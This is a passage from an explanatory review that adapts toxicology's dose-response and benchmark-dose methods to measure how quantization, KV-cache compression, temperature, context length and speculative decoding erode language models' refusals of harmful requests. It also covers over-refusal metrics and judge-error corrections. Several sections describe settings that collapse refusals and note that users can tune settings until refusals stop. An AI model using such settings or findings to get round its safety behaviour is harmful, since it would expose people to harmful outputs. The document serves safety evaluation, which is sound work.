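# Dose-response methods for measuring how deployment settings affect the safety of language models

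## Why treat a deployment setting like a dose?

Toxicologists use dose-response analysis to measure how harm grows with the amount of a substance, and they use the resulting curve to set limits on exposure. A similar question arises for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and then test whether they do. But an operator can run the same trained model in many ways, and may store its numbers less precisely to save memory, make its choice of tokens more random, give it longer documents to read, or speed it up with a smaller helper model. These choices are called deployment settings, and each may change how often the model refuses.

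Developers usually test one configuration, the baseline build, which in most cases stores each of the model's internal numbers in 16 bits, but users often get a different one. Most chat models on laptops and phones are 4-bit copies, according to Kaya (2026) in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, and third parties often make them with a single command. Whoever makes the copy tends to check that it is still capable, but not that it still refuses harmful requests. Refusals can drop even when capability changes little. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, held up better at 4 bits than any other model on medical exam questions, losing 1.7 percent on one set. Its refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell by 17.8 percent, the largest fall of any model in the comparison.

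Most studies compare only two settings, the baseline and one alternative. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, object that this design cannot tell gradual decline from a sudden drop. They ran three models at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits on questions whose text does not settle the answer, so that any answer other than "unknown" relies on a stereotype. They then took the questions on which the 16-bit model never chose the stereotype in five runs, and counted how many drew a stereotyped answer at lower precision. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the share was 0.5 percent at 8 bits, 1.3 at 6, 3.4 at 4 and 21.1 at 3. A straight line between the 16-bit and 3-bit results would put the share at 4 bits near 19 percent, almost six times too high, while extending a line from the 16-bit and 4-bit results would give less than 4 percent at 3 bits.

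The drop can be even steeper. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) compressed the working memory of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The share of its refusals that turned into compliance rose from 0.8 percent at 3 bits to 91.8 percent at 2 bits. The safety of Mistral's Mixtral-8x7B declined gradually before it also collapsed at 2 bits. A study that tested Gemma-2 at only two settings could have reported near-perfect safety or near-total failure, depending on which setting the researcher picked.

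### What the settings do

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model has billions of them. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, so at 4 bits each weight takes one of sixteen values. Seven billion weights need about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 at 4 bits, plus a little overhead, and this difference often determines whether a model fits on a laptop. Quantization also adds a small rounding error to almost every weight, which operators accept to save memory and time. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, describes the practice as part of the default route to deployment for local and low-budget use. Across 51 combinations of model and storage format, Kadadekar found nine in which measured text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

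Operators can also quantize the KV cache, which stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. The model uses these vectors to generate each new token, and storing them avoids recomputing them. In a conversation of hundreds of thousands of tokens, they take up most of the memory. Storing each number in these vectors in 8, 4 or 2 bits leaves room for longer conversations or more users. This doesn't change the weights, but it adds rounding error to the calculation of how much attention the model gives each earlier token. Xu and colleagues note that developers almost always evaluate these methods on speed, accuracy and perplexity (how well the model predicts a reference text), without measuring refusals.

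Temperature governs how randomly the model picks its next token. The model gives each candidate token a score z, and the probability of picking token i is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. Suppose only two openings are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the refusal scores higher by 2. At T = 0.5 the compliant opening comes up about 2 percent of the time, at T = 1 about 12 percent, at T = 2 about 27 percent. At a temperature of zero the model by convention always takes the highest-scoring token. Operators raise the temperature for variety, in fiction or brainstorming, and lower it where they want consistent answers. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) makes the safety worry specific: a higher temperature adds randomness to the opening tokens, which matter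 most for security. The evidence is mixed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a typical two-setting comparison, reports that models based on Meta's Llama were always more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, while models based on Mistral showed no discernible difference.

The context is everything the model reads before it writes the next token, including the operator's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Operators allow longer contexts so that a model can work through a whole code base or carry out a long task as an agent, and users then fill as much of the space as they like. Even the direction of a longer context's effect on safety is uncertain. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), agents' refusal rates shifted unpredictably as the researchers padded the context, and some models refused considerably more often.

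A large language model normally runs once for each token it writes. Speculative decoding saves time by having a small draft model guess the next several tokens, which the large target model then checks in one pass. The target keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects and continues from there. The operator chooses how many tokens to draft and how strict the check is. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) explains that a strict check preserves the target model's output probabilities exactly, while a looser one, "typical acceptance", trades some of that fidelity for speed. The safety concern is that a draft model with weaker training against harmful requests might make the target's output less safe too.

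### How toxicologists get from a harm to a limit

*Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail the sequence of steps that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) follows. An invented bread preservative, with invented figures, can illustrate these steps.

Toxicologists begin with the hazard, which is the harm a substance can cause, whether or not anyone takes in enough to be harmed. Suppose early studies suggest that the preservative injures the liver. The toxicologists next choose an adverse effect to measure, in this case liver lesions. An adverse effect must matter for health, not just be statistically detectable. They then feed groups of 50 rats 0, 10, 30 or 100 milligrams of the preservative per kilogram of body weight each day. The rats on zero are the control group, treated the same as the others except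 for the dose, so their lesions show the background rate.

Suppose 2, 2, 4 and 15 rats develop lesions. The difference between 2 and 4 could easily be due to chance, but a difference as large as that between 2 and 15 is very unlikely to be. The highest dose with no detected effect is therefore 30 milligrams per kilogram a day. It can serve as the point of departure, which is the dose used to calculate a limit, though EFSA now prefers a benchmark dose, taken from a curve fitted to all four groups. Regulators set the limit well below the point of departure because people differ from rats and from one another. Dividing by a customary factor of 100 gives a limit of 0.3 milligrams. Exposure is the amount people take in. If people who eat the bread get 0.05 milligrams per kilogram a day, their exposure is one six-hundredth of the point of departure and below the limit, so the bread passes.

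| Step | Preservative | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the hazard | It can injure the liver | Rounding the weights can weaken refusals |
| Choose an adverse effect | Liver lesions | The model fulfils a harmful request |
| Measure at several doses and a control | Rats on 10, 30 and 100 mg, and on none | The same prompts at 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits, and on the baseline build |
| Find a point of departure | 30 mg | The largest departure from the baseline build at which added harm stays small |
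| Compare with exposure | 0.05 mg a day from bread | The settings in real use, and the harmful requests that reach them |
| Set a limit | 0.3 mg a day | The lowest precision or highest temperature that the developer supports |

Exposure is the part of the dose analogy that fits least well. A rat that receives a dose suffers the harm itself, but when a model receives one, the harm falls on someone else. Exposure to a setting therefore has to be measured by the number of requests that run under it and the share of them that are harmful. If a service handles ten million requests a day at 4 bits, one in a thousand is harmful, and the 4-bit build fulfils 2 percentage points more of those than the baseline, the setting adds 200 harmful answers a day. On a service with a thousand requests a day, the same curve and setting would add one every fifty days.

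### How far the borrowing has gone

Several papers from 2026 use the phrase "dose-response", and a few fit slopes. Rath and Maliakkal fitted a logistic regression in which each bit of precision removed raises the odds of a stereotyped answer by about 2 percent. Over the thirteen bits from 16 down to 3, that compounds to roughly 31 percent, but the average rates they report imply a rise of about 50 percent. A single slope produces this kind of error when the curve stays almost flat and then bends. Kaya treated the rounding error itself as the dose, scaling it from its exact negative to twice its actual size in two small models, and got nearly straight lines. Kadadekar varied the number of drafted tokens from 1 to 12 with a 70-billion-parameter target model and found a slope of zero. That run had no control in which the target model worked alone, so it shows that drafting twelve tokens was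 no worse than drafting one, but not whether drafting at all made a difference.

Other papers use more of the dose-response vocabulary but apply it to interventions that are not deployment settings in this sense. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour in a chosen direction. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) measures the response to steering strength at three levels of precision and finds a threshold past which the model stops immediately and returns nothing. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) borrows the distinction from pharmacology between potency (how little of a drug has an effect) and efficacy (how large the effect can get). *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) estimates an ED50, the dose that produces an effect in half of cases, for text injected into a model that keeps reading its own output. About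 40 tokens made the loop end somewhere different from its control run in half of cases. When the loop's memory was short and only a visible jump that lasted to the end counted as an effect, no dose up to 400 tokens produced one in half of cases.

The nearest thing to a benchmark dose comes from Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had to rewrite meaningless text according to a list of word-replacement rules. Kutomanov modelled the chance of a correct replacement over 642,430 trials and estimated that accuracy falls to 95 percent at about 37 or 38 rules. As with a benchmark dose, Kutomanov fixed the response first, then solved the curve for the number of rules that produces it and reported the uncertainty. The paper explicitly draws the parallel with effective doses. But it measures accuracy rather than safety, varies the prompt rather than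 how an operator serves the model, and tests only one model. The estimate also halves, to about 18 or 19 rules, when every word in the text needs replacing.

A full benchmark-dose analysis fixes a small change in a safety outcome, fits curves and reports the matching dose with its bounds. Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no such analysis of a deployment setting. A much lighter search found no regulator that has adopted the method for language models, so the evidence about regulators is weaker. Food regulators have used the method for two decades. EFSA recommended benchmark doses in 2005 for substances that damage DNA and cause cancer, and in 2009 for chemical risk assessment generally, according to *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework* by the Committee on Toxicity (COT), which advises the British government. The US Environmental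 Protection Agency followed with technical guidance in 2012. The lack of such analyses for language models fits a wider complaint in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 benchmarks, that the field overlooks methods other disciplines spent decades developing to model and measure risk.

### Where models differ from rats

Testing a model takes few resources. Rath and Maliakkal collected 911,100 answers on Apple hardware. Researchers can also give the same prompt to every build, so each prompt serves as its own control, whereas a toxicologist cannot test the same rat at every dose. Runs can repeat exactly, too. When Kaya regenerated 100 replies from the same 16-bit weights, always taking the top-scoring token, the text was identical. However, moving to 8 bits changed the verdict on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, some in each direction, while the overall rate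 of harmful replies stayed about the same. Single answers are therefore not trustworthy, and only a shift in the rate counts as evidence that the setting had an effect.

The harder difference is that one model can't stand in for another the way laboratory rats of the same strain can. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, refusals collapsed at 6 bits in one model and only at 2 bits in another of similar size. Kaya found that the direction of the effect can differ too. A 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied with 10.3 percentage points fewer jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals) than its original, while a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B was more likely to continue a harmful reply once the researcher had written the first few words. 4-bit copies made in another way, using the popular Q4_K_M format, showed no detectable change for either model. More and colleagues think the benchmark-dose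 method could work well outside toxicology as long as the response moves in one direction as the dose rises. That condition may hold within one model and one way of rounding, but a limit found there can't be assumed to apply to another model or another 4-bit format.

Users may also choose the dose, whereas people who buy bread don't choose how much preservative is in it. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can quantize them as far as they like, and many services let customers set the temperature. Someone who wants harmful answers can try settings until the refusals stop, so the average exposure is a poor guide to that person's exposure. A limit would not stop them for long because, as Kaya points out, anyone who has the weights can remove the safety training directly. A limit could instead help people who run a 4-bit copy in good faith and assume that it refuses what the original refused.

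## Which harmful response should be measured?

A language model can become less safe in several ways, and a deployment setting may affect each differently. Researchers most often measure the refusal rate on plainly harmful requests. They also measure stereotyped answers, false statements and the success rate of jailbreak prompts. Another failure is refusing harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill weeds. This failure matters partly because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests.

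A change in the refusal rate can be hard to interpret by itself. If quantization damages a model so badly that it writes gibberish, it stops refusing harmful requests but doesn't give usable instructions. A rise in refusals is also ambiguous unless the researcher tests harmless requests. Kadadekar classifies a copy as over-refusing if its text quality fell by at least 5 percentage points while its refusals rose by at least 5. This is indirect evidence of over-refusal because it doesn't count how many harmless requests the copy refused.

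### Yes-or-no outcomes and continuous ones

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993) distinguishes quantal responses, which each animal either shows or doesn't, from continuous ones such as body weight. Fulfilling a harmful request is a quantal response, but it depends on a continuous quantity, the model's score for a refusal minus its score for a compliant answer. Suppose this difference is 2 at 16-bit precision and 0.5 at 4-bit precision. At a temperature of zero, the model refuses in both cases, so a yes-or-no test shows no effect. At a temperature of 1, the chance of a compliant opening rises from 12 percent to 38 percent.

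Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, found a hidden shift of this kind in models that answer questions about images. Storing the weights in 4 bits changed only 265 of 9,000 answers and barely affected accuracy. But the scores behind the answers could move towards those the model gives when averaged image data replace the real picture.

A continuous outcome can therefore reveal damage earlier, and the European guidance by More and colleagues uses the same set of curves for both kinds of data. It is harder to decide how large a shift counts as harm. In an invented example from EPA, rats on 5 milligrams per kilogram gained 2 percent less weight than the controls. The difference was statistically significant, but the assessors considered it biologically unimportant. At 25 milligrams per kilogram, the rats gained 20 percent less and had fatty livers, which the assessors did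 count as harm. There is no similar agreed cut-off for refusal scores, so for now they work better as a warning sign than as the basis for a limit.

### Net change and flips

Researchers can summarise yes-or-no results by the net change in the rate or by the share of individual answers that flip. Suppose the baseline build fulfils 200 of 1,000 harmful requests. A 4-bit copy fulfils 60 that the baseline refused and refuses 50 that the baseline fulfilled. The net change is 10 requests, or 1 percentage point, but 110 answers flipped. Extra risk is the net change divided by the 800 requests refused at baseline, or 1.25 percent. Rath and Maliakkal's measure follows only the questions that the baseline answered without a stereotype. Here, it would correspond to 60 out of 800, or 7.5 percent. Random changes can raise that figure even when the overall rate stays the same.

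Flips also make the net change harder to measure. In this example, the 95 percent confidence interval for the net change runs from about −1 to +3 points. If 10 answers had become harmful and none had become harmless, the interval would run from about 0.4 to 1.6 points.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips". In most of its comparisons, compressing a model changed accuracy by 2 percent or less, but 5 percent or more of the answers could change, and up to 13.6 percent did. Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in bias tests of ten models, each quantized in five ways. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, 13 to 14 percent of answers flipped even where the average bias score did not change significantly. When the model was uncertain, 10 to 20 percent of its answers flipped,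 compared with under 2 percent on most tests when it was confident.

These flips did not affect everyone equally. Across all the quantized models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1 percent and those about men rose by 1.6 percent. Across the quantized copies of Qwen2.5-14B alone, the former fell by 10.3 percent and the latter rose by 7 percent. The net change is still the more relevant number for a limit on harm, because harm depends on how many harmful answers people receive, but it needs to be calculated separately for each group the answers affect. Even restarting the software can cause some flips, and *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work that counts only the flips above that background level.

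### Can text quality stand in for safety?

Operators would save work if the quality check they already run on a quantized copy also covered safety. Kadadekar tested whether it does on six models from four families, all with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. The test covered 51 combinations of model and format, including GGUF copies, which are common on personal computers, at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. It also included eleven 4-bit copies made with AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to determine how to round the weights. Each combination was given about 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, false beliefs and stereotypes.

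Kadadekar classed a copy as a "hidden danger" if, compared with the baseline, its refusal rate fell by at least 10 percentage points while its quality fell by no more than 2. The baseline was the 16-bit model or, where that was unavailable, the most precise copy. Nine copies met the rule. Refusals fell most, by 68.2 points, in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, while its BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a text with that of a reference answer, rose by 8.5. Refusals fell least, by 12.3 points, in a GPTQ copy of Mistral-7B and a 2-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B. A 2-bit copy of Mistral-7B narrowly failed to qualify because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

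| Format | Copies | Hidden danger | Nearly | Rejected after all safety checks | Largest change in refusals, by the machine judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K (6-bit) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M (5-bit) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M (4-bit) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S (3-bit) | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K (2-bit) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 16.4 |
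| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 51.4 |

Adjusting the quality threshold would not fix the shortcut, because quality and safety had no consistent relationship. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and the measures in every pair rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. For example, BERTScore and refusals rose together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three.

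The main safety judge was a language model, Gemma 3 12B, so Kadadekar had a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. The two agreed on 89.9 percent overall but only 73.8 percent for false statements, and the relabelling did not change the category of any of the ten copies. The choice of measure still matters in milder cases. The rule uses a direct refusal score, on which the 3-bit Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.6 points. By the main judge's labels, no 3-bit copy changed by more than 8.2 points, so the same model would fall short of the 10-point cut-off. The AWQ and GPTQ versions of Llama-3.2-1B changed enough to pass the cut-off on either measure. No people checked the labels, though, and two models can make the same mistakes. The tests also left out long conversations, languages other than English and models above the 7-billion-parameter class.

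Multiple-choice accuracy is no better as a substitute. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* tested five models, three of them trained on medical text, on exam questions and 450 harmful medical requests. Three of the five also wrote free-text advice. At 4 bits, the worst losses were 19.7 percent on multiple choice, 23 percent on free-text advice and 28.3 percent on refusals. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that lost 23 percent on advice, lost only 0.4 percent on one of the exams. Meditron-7B had the largest loss of refusals but lost nothing on any of the three multiple-choice tests. However, its baseline score on two of those tests was close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose.

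These percentages are relative to each model's baseline score. Meditron went from about 46 refusals in 450 requests to 33, a fall of 2.9 percentage points. If every reply that isn't a refusal counts as harmful, the relative loss of refusals equals the extra risk, because 1 − P(0) is then the baseline refusal rate. A model that rarely refuses at baseline can therefore show a large extra risk after a small absolute change.

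### Choosing the critical effect

When a substance has several harmful effects, toxicologists usually base the limit on the critical effect, because a dose too low to cause it should also be too low to cause the others. EPA's *Risk Assessment for Other Effects* defines the critical effect as the first adverse effect, or its known precursor, to appear in the most sensitive species as the dose rises. EFSA's glossary entry refers to a vulnerable population instead. Suppose a researcher tests a model quantized to 8, 6, 4, 3 and 2 bits and first detects more stereotyped answers at 4 bits, more fulfilled harmful requests at 3 and more false statements at 2. The increase in stereotyped answers is the critical effect, and a developer who supports nothing below 6 bits avoids all three increases.

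This works only if the study measured the most sensitive outcome, and that outcome differs between models. In the clinical study, Llama-3.1-8B at 4 bits gave much worse free-text advice but refused slightly more of the harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits lost only 3 percent on advice but far more of its refusals. A researcher who identified the critical effect in one model and relied on it for the other would have tested the wrong outcome.

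When a study measures many outcomes, the one that appears most sensitive may do so by chance. In Hua and colleagues' bias tests, 17.8 percent of the changes looked statistically significant, but only 11.4 percent did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The clinical study's most alarming result, a 26.8 percent loss in Qwen2.5-7B's advice on emergencies, comes from 19 cases. A limit should protect vulnerable subgroups such as emergencies, but researchers need to repeat this result on new cases before basing a limit on it.

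The first effect to appear may also be minor. For short exposures to air pollutants, EPA lists separate levels for mild, serious and life-threatening effects. A developer could likewise set a strict limit for help with weapons and a looser one for refusals of harmless questions.

A known precursor would reduce the work of testing, and Kadadekar looked for one. The internal direction associated with refusing did not work as a precursor, because it stayed almost the same in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. A score based on changes in the wording of refusals flagged all ten dangerous copies and placed 23 of the 45 quantized copies in its low-risk group. But the score's weights and cut-offs were fitted to the same 45 copies, so it needs testing on other models. Until a precursor passes such a test, researchers have to measure the harmful behaviour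 itself.

### How an imperfect judge distorts the rate

Studies of this size rarely have people read every reply. They usually identify refusals with a keyword search or another language model, and these methods can produce very different results. For the Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B, Kadadekar found that the two methods gave refusal rates 65 percentage points apart.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it correctly passes. The rate it reports is

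observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the formula with a judge that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If 5 percent of replies are harmful, the judge flags 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 33 percent of them, mostly false alarms. If 15 percent are harmful, it flags 39 percent.

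Subtracting one build's rate from the other's cancels most of the false alarms. The remaining difference is the true change multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.6 here, so a true rise of 10 points appears as 6. Ratios are distorted much more. Harm that has tripled appears to rise by less than a fifth. Extra risk is distorted less, at 9.0 percent instead of 10.5. If the judge caught every harmful reply, extra risk would be exactly right however many false alarms it raised, because they would shrink the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

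All of this assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both builds, which may not be true because quantization can change how a model writes. Kadadekar found that copies that lost more refusals also tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings. Claude Sonnet 4 was also stricter than Gemma about harmful content with disclaimers, so if a copy adds more disclaimers, Gemma could miss harmful responses that Claude Sonnet 4 would flag. The table uses invented rates to show what can happen if the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on the baseline build.

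| Judge's errors on the 4-bit copy | True harmful rate, baseline to 4-bit | Observed rate, baseline to 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5% to 15% | 33% to 39% |
| More false alarms (specificity 0.6) | 5% to 5% | 33% to 42.5% |
| More missed harm (sensitivity 0.5) | 5% to 15% | 33% to 33% |

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a judge's unequal errors reversed the result. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, but a judge model scored it 12.7 points lower because the judge was much less reliable on Gemma's answers. Two builds of one model probably write more alike than Gemma and Qwen do, so the judge's errors on them should cancel better. The risk is greater if the judge also changes with the setting. In the clinical study, each model graded its own free-text advice, so the 4-bit copies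 had 4-bit judges. One model's score rose by 9.3 percent at 4 bits, which the study attributes to this self-grading rather than to better advice.

Judge errors distort the flip count more than the net change, because errors that cancel in the net change add up in the flip count. Suppose neither build writes harmful replies, but their wording differs enough that the judge's mistakes on one are unrelated to its mistakes on the other. The judge in the example would then find no net change on average, but a flip in 42 percent of replies. Hua and colleagues checked their judge and found that on some datasets only 40 to 55 percent of the bias changes it flagged were real, so they treat the flip rates on those datasets as upper bounds.

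If a researcher knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The error rates have to come from replies that people have labelled, and it matters which model wrote them. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models in the biology comparison, the correction made the result worse, moving it from −12.7 points to −33. In a dose-response study, people should therefore label a sample of replies from every build, especially the baseline and the highest dose. The samples also can't be very small. With the judge in the example and an observed rate of 30 percent, Lee and colleagues calculate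 that narrowing the confidence interval to 10 points takes about 200 labelled replies, even with an unlimited number of test prompts.

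## What is the dose when a model is stored with fewer bits?

The obvious unit of dose for a preservative is milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The unit puts doses in order, since 30 milligrams is more than 10, and it has a true zero, which the control group receives. Equal doses also have comparable effects, so 30 milligrams from one factory should harm rats about as much as 30 milligrams from another. Otherwise, a curve fitted to one batch would not predict the effects of the next.

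If the dose is the number of bits removed per weight from a 16-bit baseline, doses can be ranked, and the baseline itself is the zero dose. It is much less clear whether equal doses have comparable effects, because "4 bits" specifies how many values a weight can take but not which values, or how the software chooses among them.

### What rounding does to a weight

Quantization software typically splits the weights into small groups, often of 32, 64 or 128, and gives each group its own grid of evenly spaced values. A grid with b bits has 2^b values, and so 2^b − 1 gaps between them. The width of a gap is called the step, and Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, give it as

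step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1).

The software then rounds every weight to the nearest value on the grid. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.3 to 0.3. At 4 bits the step is 0.6 / 15 = 0.04, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.06.

No weight moves by more than half a step. If the errors e fall evenly between −step/2 and +step/2, averaging their squares over that interval gives the noise power:

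noise power = (1/step) × ∫ e² de = step² / 12.

In the example this is about 0.00013, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.012.

Removing one bit roughly halves the number of gaps, so it doubles the step and quadruples the noise power. The increase is a little larger at low precision. Going from 4 bits to 3 leaves 7 gaps instead of 15 and multiplies the noise power by 4.6, and going from 3 bits to 2 multiplies it by 5.4. The baseline build has zero error on this scale because error is measured from the baseline's own weights.

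### Bits removed, step size or noise power?

The choice of scale can determine whether harm appears to grow steadily or suddenly. Rath and Maliakkal made all their builds the same way, with groups of 64 weights, so the arithmetic above applies. Their measure is the share of previously unstereotyped answers that become stereotyped, which is zero at 16 bits by definition. For each scale, the table shows what a straight line from that zero to the 3-bit result for Phi-3.5-mini predicts at the other precisions. Steps and noise powers are relative to 4 bits.

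| Bits | Step | Noise power | Measured share | Predicted from bits removed | Predicted from step | Predicted from noise power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 13.0% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.3% | 16.2% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.4% | 19.5% | 9.8% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 21.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% | 21.1% |

The number of bits removed is by far the worst scale. The last bit removed adds over three times as much noise power as the previous twelve together, but this scale counts every bit equally, so the effect seems to jump suddenly at the last one. Noise power comes closest to the results at 4 bits, and step size comes closest at 8 and 6. Some of the small shares at 8 and 6 bits may just be random flips.

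Different outcomes might follow different scales because they respond differently to the same error. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) starts from a small error that shifts every token's score slightly. The gap between the two leading tokens shifts in proportion to the error, and the model's choice changes when the gap changes sign, so the number of changed choices should grow with the step. KL divergence, which measures how far the whole set of token probabilities has moved from the original model's, is at its minimum when nothing has changed. It therefore grows with the square of the error, as noise power does.

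Almeida Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models. For rounding to between 8 and 3 bits, the share of choices that changed grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The relationship broke down at 2 bits, because between 94 and 100 percent of the choices had changed.

Malinovskii and colleagues reach a similar square law for perplexity. Under their assumptions, a small quantization error raises perplexity by approximately

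α₁t₁² + α₂t₂² + … + α_L t_L²,

where t is the size of the error in a layer relative to its weights, and α is that layer's sensitivity. The sensitivities don't depend on how the weights were rounded. Malinovskii and colleagues found that this predicted perplexity well between about 3 and 8 bits.

That result suggests a fourth scale, the change in likelihood, meaning the probability a build gives to a reference text. It takes little compute to measure and works for any format, including those with unevenly spaced grids. However, it depends on both the text and the model. In Almeida Felicio's data, the number of changed choices per unit of root KL divergence varied fourfold across models and texts. Likelihood is also averaged over ordinary text, so a shift confined to refusals could leave it almost unchanged.

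### The dose given and the dose that arrives

Toxicologists distinguish the dose an animal is given from the dose that reaches the organ at risk. The gut absorbs very little liquid mercury but nearly all the methylmercury in contaminated fish, so the weight of mercury swallowed is a poor guide to how much reaches the brain.

The number of bits on a model's label is a dose given, and the label is sometimes inaccurate. In *QuantiBias*, Ferrara (2026) measured the files of quantized copies of Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Two builds labeled "3-bit" stored 4.3 and 4.0 bits per weight. The "2-bit" Qwen build stored 2.8 on average and mixed eight quantization types, with the output layer at 4.5 bits and the largest block of weights at 2.1. A researcher who grouped builds by label would treat one that stores about 4 bits per weight as having the same dose as one that stores 3.

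Even an accurate bit count doesn't determine the size of the error, because the step also depends on the range of the group. One extreme weight therefore makes the step larger for every weight in its group. If a single outlier doubled the range in the earlier example to 1.2, the 4-bit step would rise from 0.04 to 0.08, almost as much as if the weights had lost a bit. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains that many newer methods transform the weights before rounding to spread such outliers out. Smaller groups also help because fewer weights share each outlier, but storing a scale for every group takes up space.

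A layer multiplies its weights by its inputs, so a rounding error changes the output more when the affected weight receives large inputs. Methods such as GPTQ use sample text to find a rounding that changes the layer's output as little as possible, even if individual weights end up further from their original values. *Q-resafe* (2025) warns that datasets used to help quantize a model, such as this sample text, may introduce safety risks.

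Whether a model refuses ultimately depends on the margin by which the refusal's score exceeds that of a compliant answer. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) models this comparison for reward models, which are used in training to score answers. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to a margin m, the chance that the preference flips is Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, the preference flips about 2 percent of the time at a margin of 2 and about 31 percent of the time at a margin of 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 89 percent of the flips occurred at margins under 2σ.

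The ratio σ/m is a candidate for the dose that reaches the organ, and it explains how the same format could break a weak refusal but leave a firm one intact. But the formula failed for some language models that served as judges. It predicted that a 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B would flip 23.6 percent of its judgments, but the model flipped 37.6 percent. Kaya cites an earlier comparison that also found that the weakest refusals broke first and that random noise predicted fewer flips than real 4-bit rounding caused. Rounding error evidently has some effect beyond that of random noise of the same size.

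### Does the size of the error determine its effect?

Kaya tested this directly on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, and specified the main tests before collecting their data. Each comparison gave the same prompts to two builds. The forced-start test used 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. The free-start test used 400 jailbreak prompts, and the model began each reply itself. A larger Qwen model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

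Kaya used the 8-bit builds as a reference for the effect of a tiny error. They predicted ordinary text as well as the originals, but under a forced start only 7 to 35 percent of their replies matched the original's word for word. Verdicts flipped on up to a tenth of prompts, but the rates of harmful replies changed by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all consistent with zero. The verdicts probably flipped because many of these replies are close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so a small error that changes an early token can change whether the rest of the reply complies.

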